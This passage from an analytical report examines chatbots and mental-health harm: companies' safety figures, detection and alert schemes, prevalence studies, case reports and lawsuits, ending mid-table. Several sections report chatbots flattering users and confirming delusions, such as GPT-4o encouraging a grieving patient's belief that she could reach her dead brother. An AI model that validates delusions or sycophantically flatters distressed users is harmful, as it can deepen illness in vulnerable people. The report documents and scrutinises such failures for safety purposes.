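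### OpenAI's results from October 2025

Much of this came from a new version of GPT-5 that OpenAI deployed on 3 October 2025. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the work, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company measured the change in three ways, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the results for three subjects.

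| Subject | Fall in unsatisfactory replies in real use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Satisfactory replies in an automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

The first and last columns of results compare the new version with GPT-5 as it was on 15 August. The gains were largest on the automated test. On psychosis and mania, failures in that test fell from 73 to 8 in every hundred, a reduction of 89 per cent, compared with an estimated 65 per cent in real use.

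The automated test is less trustworthy partly because OpenAI used the same detailed guides to teach the model and to track its performance. A model trained towards a set of criteria should do well on them. The clinicians provide a more independent check, although they belonged to the company's network and agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. In conversations about psychosis and related problems, they still found about 61 undesired replies from the new model for every 100 from GPT-4o. The company chose these conversations because they were hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

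OpenAI also claimed that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". It made this claim only for suicide and self-harm, and the accompanying chart concerns users who ask for instructions. OpenAI didn't say how many turns the conversations had, or whether the 95 per cent refers to single replies or whole conversations. If it refers to replies, a conversation with a hundred such requests could contain nearly five failures.

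A year later the company had a higher figure. In extended simulated conversations, again about self-harm, roughly 99 per cent of replies from newer models followed safety policy, compared with 86 per cent from an earlier one. These figures come from Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026.

For delusions, the October 2025 post gives an example instead of a score for long conversations. After "many earlier messages", a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges his fear, tells him plainly that no outside force can do this, takes him through a calming exercise and suggests he talk to a professional or a friend. The reply is good, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how typical it is.

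### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (December 2025) describes a classifier that scans active conversations on the company's website, Claude.ai, for suicidal thoughts, including those in fiction. When the classifier finds any, a banner offers helplines suited to the user's country. Anthropic gives no figures on how many people use the helplines.

Anthropic tested the model without the system prompt it normally receives on Claude.ai. For the hardest test, Anthropic used real conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental-health struggles that users had shared through the feedback button. An older Claude model had written the replies, sometimes badly, and the tested model had to continue the conversations as if those replies were its own. The figures are percentages of appropriate responses.

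| Test on suicide and self-harm | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with clear risk | 97.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| A conversation of several turns | 56 | 78 | 86 |
| Taking over a real conversation | 36 | 73 | 91 |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 are 1.4 points apart on single messages, 30 points apart over several turns, and 55 points apart on the real conversations. A company that tested only single messages would have seen almost no sign that Opus 4.1 did so much worse on the other two tests.

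An outside test by Common Sense Media (2026), an American child-safety organisation, gives some support. The testers used accounts that posed as 13- to 17-year-olds, although Claude.ai is only for adults. When they signalled a crisis, Claude offered help and kept offering it even if they pushed back or changed the subject.

The results on sycophancy are much worse. Anthropic gave its newer models a broad set of older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10 per cent of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 per cent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent. This time the company hadn't selected conversations with bad replies, so some may have needed no correction and the scores may be too low. Even so, Opus 4.5 recovered in 91 per cent of crisis conversations. It seems to have learned how to respond to suicide risk but not to withdraw its own praise, and praise was central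 to Brooks's case.

Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasised disagreement. Testers sometimes found the disagreement excessive, and Anthropic reduced it in Opus 4.5. In a separate test, one Claude model played a troubled user over dozens of exchanges and another graded the replies. The three newer models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. They seem better at keeping a conversation from becoming flattering than at changing course once it has.

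### Safety summaries

None of these measures helps if the warning signs are spread over separate conversations. On Monday a user might mention wanting to hurt someone, and on Thursday ask an ordinary-looking question about that person's routine. To help with such cases, OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026. These are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger.

A model trained for safety reasoning writes the safety summaries. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and can then calm the user, refuse to give details or suggest something safer. OpenAI keeps them for "a limited time", which it doesn't specify. They are separate from ordinary memory, which might record that a user is decoding messages in number plates as if this were a hobby. A safety summary is supposed to carry over the reason for concern. However, OpenAI limits the summaries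 to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so this user's delusion alone would not lead to one.

| Improvement in safe responses | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI ran these tests itself on simulated high-risk conversations. It didn't publish the starting rates or the number of turns, or say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. A relative gain of 50 per cent would mean that at most 67 per cent of responses were safe before, because a higher starting rate would have risen above 100 per cent. If the gain was 50 percentage points, at most half were safe before.

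Either way, this is hard to reconcile with the 95 per cent reliability that OpenAI had claimed for long conversations seven months earlier. The most likely explanation is that the earlier test involved users asking for instructions, while the later one involved requests that look harmless until the model connects them with something the user said before. The figures would also be consistent if OpenAI meant that failures had halved, but it doesn't describe them that way. A company can therefore report high reliability in long conversations while its model still misses many requests that look harmless on their own.

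It is also unclear how much the summaries contribute. When OpenAI introduced them, it also changed its policies and trained ChatGPT to use context more carefully, and it gives results only for all the changes together. Within a single conversation, the earlier messages are normally already in the context, so better training probably explains most of the result in the first row. To isolate the effect of the summaries, OpenAI would have to run the same conversations with and without them.

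OpenAI tested the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some summaries may therefore contain mistakes, and a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT too cautious with a healthy person in one conversation after another until the summary expires.

### Prompting a model to assess the user

Smaller developers can't retrain a model but can give it an extra task to do before each reply. *Lost in Delusion* compared several such tasks. It used features of 40 reported cases to create 30 fictional users, each played by a language model for 16 turns. Each user had two equally distressed versions, only one of which was delusional. By the last four turns, the user was expressing thoughts of self-harm or of harming others.

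Without help, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, suggested support at least once during those last turns in 66 per cent of the ordinary conversations and 22 per cent of the delusional ones. Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate the distress, the models detected it nearly equally often in both versions.

The researchers then tried seven changes on four open models. They left out Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, which already did too well to show an improvement. For most of the changes, the model first wrote an assessment or advice to itself, which the software inserted into the system prompt. The table gives the effect of six of the changes on the odds that a reply would suggest support. For example, multiplying the odds by 1.91 raises a probability of 20 per cent to 32 per cent.

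| Change | Odds of suggesting support |
|---|---|
| Assess delusional beliefs, then write advice on how to reply | × 1.91 |
| Assess distress | × 1.88 |
| Assess distress, then write advice | × 1.71 |
| Fixed safety instructions | × 1.71 |
| Write advice only | × 0.81, not statistically clear |
| Summarise the conversation | × 0.61 |

A model can give a helpline number and still confirm the delusion, so suggesting support is only part of a good reply. Only the first change in the table significantly reduced confirmation, and it did so specifically in the delusional conversations, with an odds ratio of 0.40 relative to its effect in the ordinary ones. The seventh change, assessing delusional beliefs without writing advice, had no clear effect.

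Asking the model to assess distress cut the odds that a reply would enable harm by 64% in ordinary conversations, but by only about 3% in delusional ones. The odds were multiplied by 0.36 in ordinary conversations, and a further factor of 2.69 applied in delusional ones, for a combined factor of 0.97.

The result for summaries is a reason for caution about copying OpenAI's idea. These were general summaries of the whole conversation, and the researchers suspect that the model reinforced the delusion by restating it just before replying. A note limited to signs of danger might avoid this, but no one has compared the two on the same conversations.

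Even the best change depends on the model's ability to spot a delusion, and the models that most needed help were often poor at this. OLMo-3-7B missed 80 per cent of the delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62 per cent of turns by users who were distressed but not delusional. The study also included no persecutory delusions like Stein-Erik Soelberg's. Because the simulated users reacted to each reply, the models received different messages under each change, which may account for some of the measured effects.

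### Alerting another person

OpenAI's most intrusive measures involve people outside the conversation. If its systems detect that a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025) reports that OpenAI tells the parents there is a safety risk but gives them no details of the conversation, and that it didn't identify the reviewers.

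An alert arrives only if the family has linked the accounts, the software detects the danger, the reviewers agree and the message gets through. If each step worked nine times in ten, about a third of the alerts would never arrive. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covers a report that alerts did fail to reach parents. In the same week, Common Sense Media called the teenagers' version of ChatGPT an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. In OpenAI's announcement a year earlier, one of the group's directors had described the parental controls as a good starting point.

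Adults have had a similar option since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user nominates one adult, who must accept within a week. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then aim to decide in under an hour whether to notify the contact. If they do, the contact receives a short message that includes none of the chat.

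This design respects the user's choice, but it reaches only people who have set it up in advance. When NPR (2026) looked for the feature in September, the reporter and several other users had never been prompted to use it, and a colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either. The feature didn't work in ChatGPT's voice mode, which, when asked about it, at first suggested that the user might be thinking of another app. OpenAI reported "good adoption" and gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, a suicide-prevention specialist, told NPR that ideally all users would be offered the feature before an emergency.

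### The false-alarm problem

All these triggers have to detect a small fraction of users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 700 in a million. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of these users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

correct flags: 0.90 × 700 = 630

wrong flags: 0.01 × 999,300 = 9,993

share correct: 630 ÷ (630 + 9,993) ≈ 6%

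About 94 of every 100 flagged users are then not in crisis. Catching all 700 users in crisis would raise the share of correctly flagged users to only 6.5 per cent. Reducing wrong flags to 0.1 per cent of the other users would raise it to 39 per cent. One way to do this is to count flags over many turns.

OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a footnote to its October results, comparing it to screening for a rare disease. Human review reduces false alerts but also misses some real cases. If reviewers confirmed 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly confirmed 5 per cent of the others, 567 correct alerts and about 500 wrong ones would go out. A little over half of the alerts would be right, but no alert would go out for 133 of the 700 people in crisis.

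Scale is the other difficulty. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Digital Trends. At the assumed error rates, that many users would produce about 9.6 million flags a week. Reviewing each flag for five minutes would take about 20,000 people working full time. OpenAI describes its team as small, so it must set a much higher threshold or review only a small fraction of users, such as those with a linked parent or a trusted contact.

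The harm from a false alarm depends on the measure it triggers. A company could reasonably let a 6 per cent detector trigger a more careful reply, but not a call to the police.

### Privacy, interruption and abrupt refusal

People often confide in chatbots because the conversation feels private. If they learn that a frank message may bring in a reviewer and then a parent, some will stop being frank, and the detector will lose the signs it depends on. OpenAI says that with teenagers it shares only what parents or emergency services need, and that a false alarm is better than silence. Adam Raine's case lends some support to this view. According to his parents, he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him.

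The argument for alerts is weaker for delusions than for suicide. Soelberg thought that his mother was spying on him. He could have seen an alert to her as proof, and it might have put her in more danger. Extending alerts to delusions would take more than a new classifier, because the person who receives the alert may be part of the delusion.

Interrupting conversations also annoys users who are well, as the reaction to routing showed. Defenders of intervention can reply that users need not notice it. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without safety summaries, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests on subjects such as suicide-prevention research. Both results come from the companies' own tests, and the Claude test used single messages rather than long conversations.

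The objection with the most clinical support is that a chatbot can do harm by withdrawing from the conversation. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) asked 43 therapists and trainees to play clients who reveal one risk factor after another, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. They rated 829 replies by the open model OLMo-2-32b. Only 14 per cent of the replies invited the client to keep talking about the problem, and an invitation was about one sixth as likely by the seventh message as at the first. Judd and colleagues consider this hazardous because a user who has told a chatbot what they couldn't tell the people around them may feel dismissed or abandoned when it withdraws. Clinical research also suggests that asking people about suicide doesn't give them the idea and may make suicidal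 thoughts less pressing.

The study covers one model and five orders of disclosure, and it can't separate the effect of the number of messages from that of the number of risk factors, since each message added one. The model nearly always expressed empathy, and it became more likely to name the risk as disclosures accumulated. But it named a specific source of help in only 41 per cent of replies, which means many clients would have received sympathy and a general suggestion to talk to someone.

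People who favour intervention can accept all this and still want the chatbot to stop going along with a delusion. Psychiatrists are trained to acknowledge a patient's distress without endorsing the belief behind it, and some models come close to doing this. In *Lost in Delusion*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 each confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of turns, but GPT-5.5 was about half as dismissive of the user's feelings, scoring 0.38 to Claude Haiku 4.5's 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2. These scores came from an LLM judge whose ratings of dismissiveness only weakly matched those of human raters, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

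## How common the harm is, and whether chatbots cause it

Nobody knows how many people chatbots harm, though the number matters in deciding how much interruption and lost privacy users should accept for the sake of safeguards. OpenAI, a support group and two teams of hospital researchers have published counts, but these cover different groups of people and use different definitions of a case.

| People counted | What makes someone a case | Result |
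|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| ChatGPT users in a given week | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT users in a given week | Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| People who have heard of the Human Line Project | Joining the group | About 300 members |
| 53,974 psychiatric patients in Denmark | Notes compatible with harm from a chatbot | 38 patients (0.07%) |
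| 215,712 mental-health patients in the United States | A psychotic disorder, and notes of chatbot use that worsened it | 28 patients (0.013%) |

### Signs in ChatGPT conversations

The three weekly figures come from OpenAI, which called them an initial analysis and warned that they might change substantially as its methods improved. Some users belong to more than one group, so adding the percentages would overstate the total. If the rates still held for 900 million weekly users, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning.

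Small measurement errors matter a great deal when a condition is this rare. Let p be the true share of users with such signs, s the share of them that the software finds, and f the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. The measured share is then

m = sp + f(1 − p), which gives p = (m − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose that m, the share of users flagged, is 0.07 per cent and the software finds 90 per cent of real cases. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, the true share is only 0.02 per cent. If it instead finds just 30 per cent of real cases and makes no false alarms, the true share is 0.23 per cent. OpenAI gives neither error rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the published figure is three times the true share or a third of it.

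Even software that detected symptoms perfectly would count them regardless of their cause. It would count a woman who has heard voices for ten years and asks ChatGPT about them the same way as a man whose delusion began in the chat.

According to BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?*, an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude found severe "disempowerment" in fewer than one in a thousand. This rate can't be compared with OpenAI's share of users because it is per conversation and covers something other than psychosis.

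### The support group's list

The Human Line Project had about 300 members when AFP interviewed its founder, Étienne Brisson, for The Straits Times' *‘I applied to be pope’* (2026). Most had used ChatGPT, though he had recently noticed more people spiralling with xAI's Grok. Audience Intelligence, in a second-hand account of a BBC investigation, reports 414 documented cases.

The list depends heavily on press coverage. Tom Millar, a former prison officer in Canada who had applied to be pope with ChatGPT's help, read about another Canadian's similar experience around the time he began to doubt his own discoveries. Jim, a Grok user described by the Pulitzer Center, learned of the group from a headline on his phone. More articles would probably have brought in more members even if the number of spirals had stayed the same.

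The group's list also leaves out some people who were affected. KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that friends of James, the man who tried to rescue his chatbot, knew he was excited about an AI project but not how far it had gone. If he hadn't seen the article about Allan Brooks, he might never have been counted. The list shows that several hundred people believe this happened to them or to someone close to them, which is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show how common the harm is without a total number of users to compare against.

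### Danish patients' records

Aarhus University's *New research* summarises a search of psychiatric records led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who had raised the hypothesis in 2023. The researchers searched 10.7 million notes on patients who had contact with the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty likely misspellings that ChatGPT had supplied at their request.

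They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, settled their disagreements, and judged 38 patients' notes to be compatible with harm. Eleven of these patients had delusions as the main problem, six had suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five had an eating disorder. Mania and several other problems each accounted for fewer than five patients.

Østergaard calls these cases the tip of the iceberg. The search certainly missed some, since clinicians didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots and ChatGPT was the only product named in the search terms. But "compatible with harm" is a weak criterion. A note that a patient discussed his delusion with ChatGPT might meet it even if the delusion would have followed the same course without ChatGPT.

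The 38 patients are 0.07 per cent of everyone in the records and 30 per cent of the patients whose notes mention a chatbot. The first percentage is too low as a rate of harm among users because it includes patients who never used a chatbot. The second is probably far too high because clinicians have more reason to mention a chatbot when it seems to be part of the problem. Calculating the rate among users would require the total number of patients who had used a chatbot, which nobody recorded.

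### The American patients

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search of notes from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the matching notes by hand. Of the 73 patients who remained, 28 had used a chatbot in a way that worsened their psychosis, and 17 had used one neutrally, for instance to find recipes. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

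The figure of 0.013 per cent comes from dividing the first 28 by all 215,712 mental-health patients, including those without a psychotic disorder, who could not have qualified as cases. If 5 per cent of the patients had such a disorder (an invented figure, since the paper doesn't give the real one), the rate among them would be 0.26 per cent, twenty times as high.

Bergson and colleagues write that their estimate converges with OpenAI's figures for weekly users and for messages. The similarity means little, because their estimate is a share of patients over more than three years, not a share of users in a week or of messages. The Danish figure happens to match OpenAI's 0.07 per cent exactly, though it includes eating disorders.

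Seventeen of the 28 patients with chatbot-worsened psychosis (61 per cent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users and eight of the 28 patients with AI-themed delusions. The researchers suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness, which is plausible, since someone in a first episode has no earlier one to compare it with. But some of the difference could arise because psychiatrists ask new patients what happened in the preceding weeks, and have less reason to ask patients who have had schizophrenia for twenty years.

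The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. About 23 of the study's 40 months fell after the release, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. The excess is consistent with GPT-4o's reputation for sycophancy, but also with growing use of chatbots and growing awareness among staff. As Bergson and colleagues say, their design can't establish causation.

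### Psychosis that would have happened anyway

The number of people a chatbot harms is the number of users who become ill or get worse minus the number who would have done so without it. At best, all these counts estimate how many users became ill or got worse. Estimating how many would have done so anyway requires a comparison group that resembles the users in age, illness, sleep and drug use, and differs only in its use of chatbots.

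Many ChatGPT users would develop psychosis even if the chatbot had no effect on them. If 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year, and the same rate holds for ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, that would be about 225,000 users a year. Many would have talked to ChatGPT beforehand, and some would have talked to it about their delusions. Their transcripts could look a lot like the ones published in newspapers.

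Unrecorded use makes a comparison even harder. If a hospital compared patients whose notes mention a chatbot with patients whose notes don't, the second group would include many users, so a real difference in risk between users and non-users would look smaller than it is. But clinicians are also more likely to record use that looks harmful, which would exaggerate the difference. Nobody can tell which error is larger without asking every patient the same question about chatbot use.

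### Old illness, new theme

The most sceptical view is that a chatbot supplies only the content of a delusion. People with psychosis have long believed that the radio or television was sending them messages. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) regard chatbots as the latest technology to feature in such delusions.

The American study offers some support for this. It found as many patients whose delusions involved AI but who had no documented chatbot use as patients whose psychosis a chatbot had worsened. People can apparently develop delusions about AI without a chatbot agreeing with them.

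Carlbring and Andersson think that psychosis itself is nothing new, but that the interactivity of chatbots increases the risk. Unlike a book, a chatbot can answer fluently, seem to have authority and agree with an improbable belief. The two authors also call for safeguards against sycophancy, which would do little good if chatbots supplied only the theme of a delusion.

The psychiatrist Thomas Pollak, a co-author of Morrin and colleagues' paper, said in an interview with the Pulitzer Center that people have long had delusions about machines but are now having them with machines.

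### Making an illness worse

Morrin and colleagues think chatbots might validate or amplify delusional content, particularly in users already vulnerable to psychosis. According to BGR, they leave open whether a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone without that vulnerability. This is the most common view, and it fits the cases well.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed he was receiving coded messages from online media about a "mission" and avoided drinking water for fear of dissolving them. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. Six weeks later he had improved only slightly and was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. His heavy chatbot use came after the diagnosis, so it can't have started the illness. It may have kept the illness going, but psychosis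 itself often makes people withdraw from others, and a limited response to medication has many possible causes.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, argues that the existing case reports can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or even make it worse. That is the right standard of proof, but if a patient is up all night with a chatbot that confirms his delusions, his doctor should not wait for such proof before advising him to stop, because the advice carries little risk and might help.

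The claim that chatbots harm only vulnerable people is hard to test, because after someone becomes psychotic, researchers can nearly always find something that made them vulnerable. Dennis Biesma, a Dutch IT worker of about 50, had no history of mental illness before he fell for a chatbot character called Eva. Doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder. If they are right, the chatbot brought out a hidden illness, but Biesma doubts the diagnosis because the condition usually appears much earlier in life. If researchers infer vulnerability from the illness itself, no case could count against the claim. To test it, they would have to measure vulnerability before people become ill.

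### One patient, two episodes

The argument that a chatbot can start a psychotic illness rests mainly on people with no earlier psychosis. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest clinical accounts. The patient, called Ms A, was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate.

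After a long on-call shift without sleep, Ms A began using GPT-4o. She asked it ordinary questions, but also tried to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. During a second sleepless night, she urged ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and assured her she was not crazy. A few hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced she could communicate with her brother. She recovered on an antipsychotic and went home after a week, but relapsed three months later.

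| | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | One 36-hour sleep deficit, then another sleepless night | Little sleep because of air travel |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None yet | Her psychiatrist had stopped it |
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, which encouraged the belief | GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" |
| Beliefs | She could reach her brother, and ChatGPT was testing her | She could reach her brother, and ChatGPT was taking over her phone |

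Ms A had lost sleep and was taking the stimulant in both episodes, but the chatbot gave her little encouragement in the second. This is evidence that the encouragement was not necessary, and Pierre and colleagues accept that it supports a more coincidental role for the chatbot. It is weaker evidence about the first episode, because by the second Ms A already had a belief to return to and so needed less help to arrive at it.

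Pierre and colleagues conclude from the patient's chat logs that ChatGPT helped her first delusion form, and wasn't just something the delusion was about, as a television might be. Pierre told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the idea of talking to her brother had "no precursor" and arose only during the night of heavy chatbot use. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in the case, thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause. He argued that a chatbot has no grasp of reality independent of the user's, so talking to one is like talking to an amplified version of oneself.

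Both could be right. ChatGPT might have turned a sleep-deprived woman's grief into a delusion about her brother, but without it she might have become psychotic about something else that night, or only been exhausted. It is impossible to tell from the chat logs which would have happened. A patient with fewer other risk factors would be more informative. Clinicians have since described a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who developed delusions while using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. But some people with no known risk factors become psychotic without using chatbots.

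Starting an illness and hastening one are also easy to confuse. If a chatbot brought on an episode at age 26 that would otherwise have come at 29, the case report would look the same as if the chatbot had started the illness. Even if the chatbot only hastened the illness, the patient would still have lost three years of health.

### How the 28 patients divide

Bergson and colleagues sorted their 28 patients by which of John Torous's four roles the chatbot had played. They classed it as an amplifier in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six, a catalyst in three, and a co-author in none. One case fitted none of the roles. Two raters working from the notes agreed 83 per cent of the time, and a third rater settled the disagreements.

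The study's definitions largely explain why it counted only three catalysts despite seventeen first episodes. To be a catalyst, a chatbot had to bring on new symptoms in a previously healthy person, but 25 of the 28 patients had taken psychiatric medication at some point, including at least fourteen of the seventeen in a first episode. Strictly applied, the definition would exclude Ms A because of her depression, even if ChatGPT alone had caused her psychosis. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes an amplifier as reinforcing prodromal symptoms, the early signs that precede a full episode. By that description, a chatbot could move someone from vague suspicion to psychosis and still count as an amplifier.

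The split therefore shows fairly well how ill the patients already were, but it is poor evidence of what the chatbots did. The absence of co-authors is also unsurprising, because identifying that role depends on seeing how a harmful story developed over many turns, which is visible in a chat log but seldom in a doctor's summary.

### People whom chatbots may help

In the same records, the Danish researchers found 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms, to talk through problems as they might in therapy, or for company when lonely. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. BGR wrongly reports that AI relieved loneliness in only 32 of 54,000 patients. The 32 had several uses, nobody had asked the remaining patients, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone felt better. For the same reasons, comparing these 32 with the 38 possible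 cases of harm doesn't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

Outcome measurements come mostly from apps built for mental-health support. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* reports that evaluations of two such apps, Woebot and Wysa, suggest improvements in depression and anxiety, but it describes the evidence as preliminary and mostly from feasibility and observational studies. Feasibility studies mainly test whether people will use an app, and those without a control group can't separate the app's effect from the recovery many people make on their own. Østergaard is unimpressed by the trials so far and wants chatbots to be tested in the same controlled way as other treatments.

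These results would be hard to apply to ChatGPT. *Delusions by design?* points out that psychiatric research has focused on specialised tools, while people with mental illness will increasingly use ordinary AI systems in daily life.

A chatbot could make the average user slightly less depressed and still gravely harm a few, so a successful trial would not rule out rare harm. If none of n participants becomes psychotic, the 95 per cent upper limit on the risk is roughly 3/n. A trial of 300 people with no cases therefore could not exclude a risk of one in 100, and excluding a risk of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 participants. Trials also often leave out the people most likely to become psychotic.

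### A study that could separate the readings

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a large survey of how people's risk of psychosis relates to how often and why they use AI. Unlike hospital records, a survey like this reaches people who have never seen a psychiatrist. But it measures everything at one time, so it can't establish whether heavy use came before or after the symptoms.

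Bergson and colleagues call for prospective studies that include chat logs. Such a study would enrol people before any of them became psychotic, assess their vulnerability at the start, and record their symptoms, sleep, drug use and chatbot use every month. The three interpretations predict different results for such a study.

| Reading | What the study should find |
|---|---|
| The chatbot starts the illness | More first episodes among heavy users than among otherwise similar people, with the heavy use beginning before any symptoms |
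| The chatbot amplifies it | Faster worsening after heavy or highly agreeable conversations in people who already have symptoms |
| The chatbot supplies the content | The same number of episodes and the same severity, with more delusions about AI |

The monthly records matter because early psychosis often disturbs sleep and leads people to withdraw, which could increase their chatbot use. Researchers would have to test whether heavy use in one month predicts worse symptoms in the next among people who were equally ill at the start.

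Size is the main obstacle. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two yearly risks, p₁ and p₂, at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

If heavy chatbot use doubled the risk of a first psychotic episode from 25 to 50 in 100,000, a study would need about 94,000 people in each group, followed for a year, to detect the increase. Among people at high risk, of whom perhaps 10 per cent might become psychotic in a year, detecting a doubling would take only about 200 per group. A few large clinics could run the smaller study, but it would reveal little about people without known vulnerability, the group on which Morrin and colleagues report no consensus.

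An experiment would give stronger evidence about amplification. Østergaard has proposed measuring volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they use chatbots, according to Aarhus University. A longer trial could recruit chatbot users who already have early symptoms and randomly assign half of them to a version trained not to endorse delusions. The others would keep their usual product, and clinicians would monitor both groups. Nobody would receive a more dangerous chatbot than the one they had chosen. Random assignment would tend to balance sleep, cannabis use and family history between the groups, so these would be unlikely to explain a difference in symptoms. The trial would not show whether chatbots can make a healthy person ill, since everyone in it would have symptoms at the start.

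## What courts and legislators have been asked to decide

A court that hears a case to the end has to decide whether a chatbot made someone ill, while researchers can leave the question open. In an American civil case, the plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, a lower standard than most scientists would accept. No suit over delusions or suicide linked to a chatbot appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026, so the plaintiffs' claims about causes and motives remain allegations.

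### The claims

Most of the suits use a few old claims from the law on accidents and dangerous goods.

A product has a defective design if it is unsafe even when it works as the maker intended. Under strict liability, the plaintiff has to show that the design was defective and caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), Adam Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. California juries can also weigh the risks of a design against its benefits, which usually leads to an argument about whether a safer design was available.

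Failure to warn means that the company did not tell users about a danger that it knew or should have known about, and that they would not notice themselves. Negligence means that it took less care than a reasonable company would have. Wrongful death is a claim by close relatives for their own loss, and they must prove one of the other kinds of fault.

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The lawyers summarised them, together with the Raines' earlier suit, in a memorandum attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026). *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, cautions that the memorandum is a partisan account.

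| User | Age | Harm that the lawyers attribute to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Delusions, suicidal thoughts and death |
| Joseph Ceccanti | 48 | Delusions, suicidal thoughts and death |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Delusions, suicidal thoughts and death |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 (32 elsewhere in the memorandum) | Delusions, suicidal thoughts and death |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
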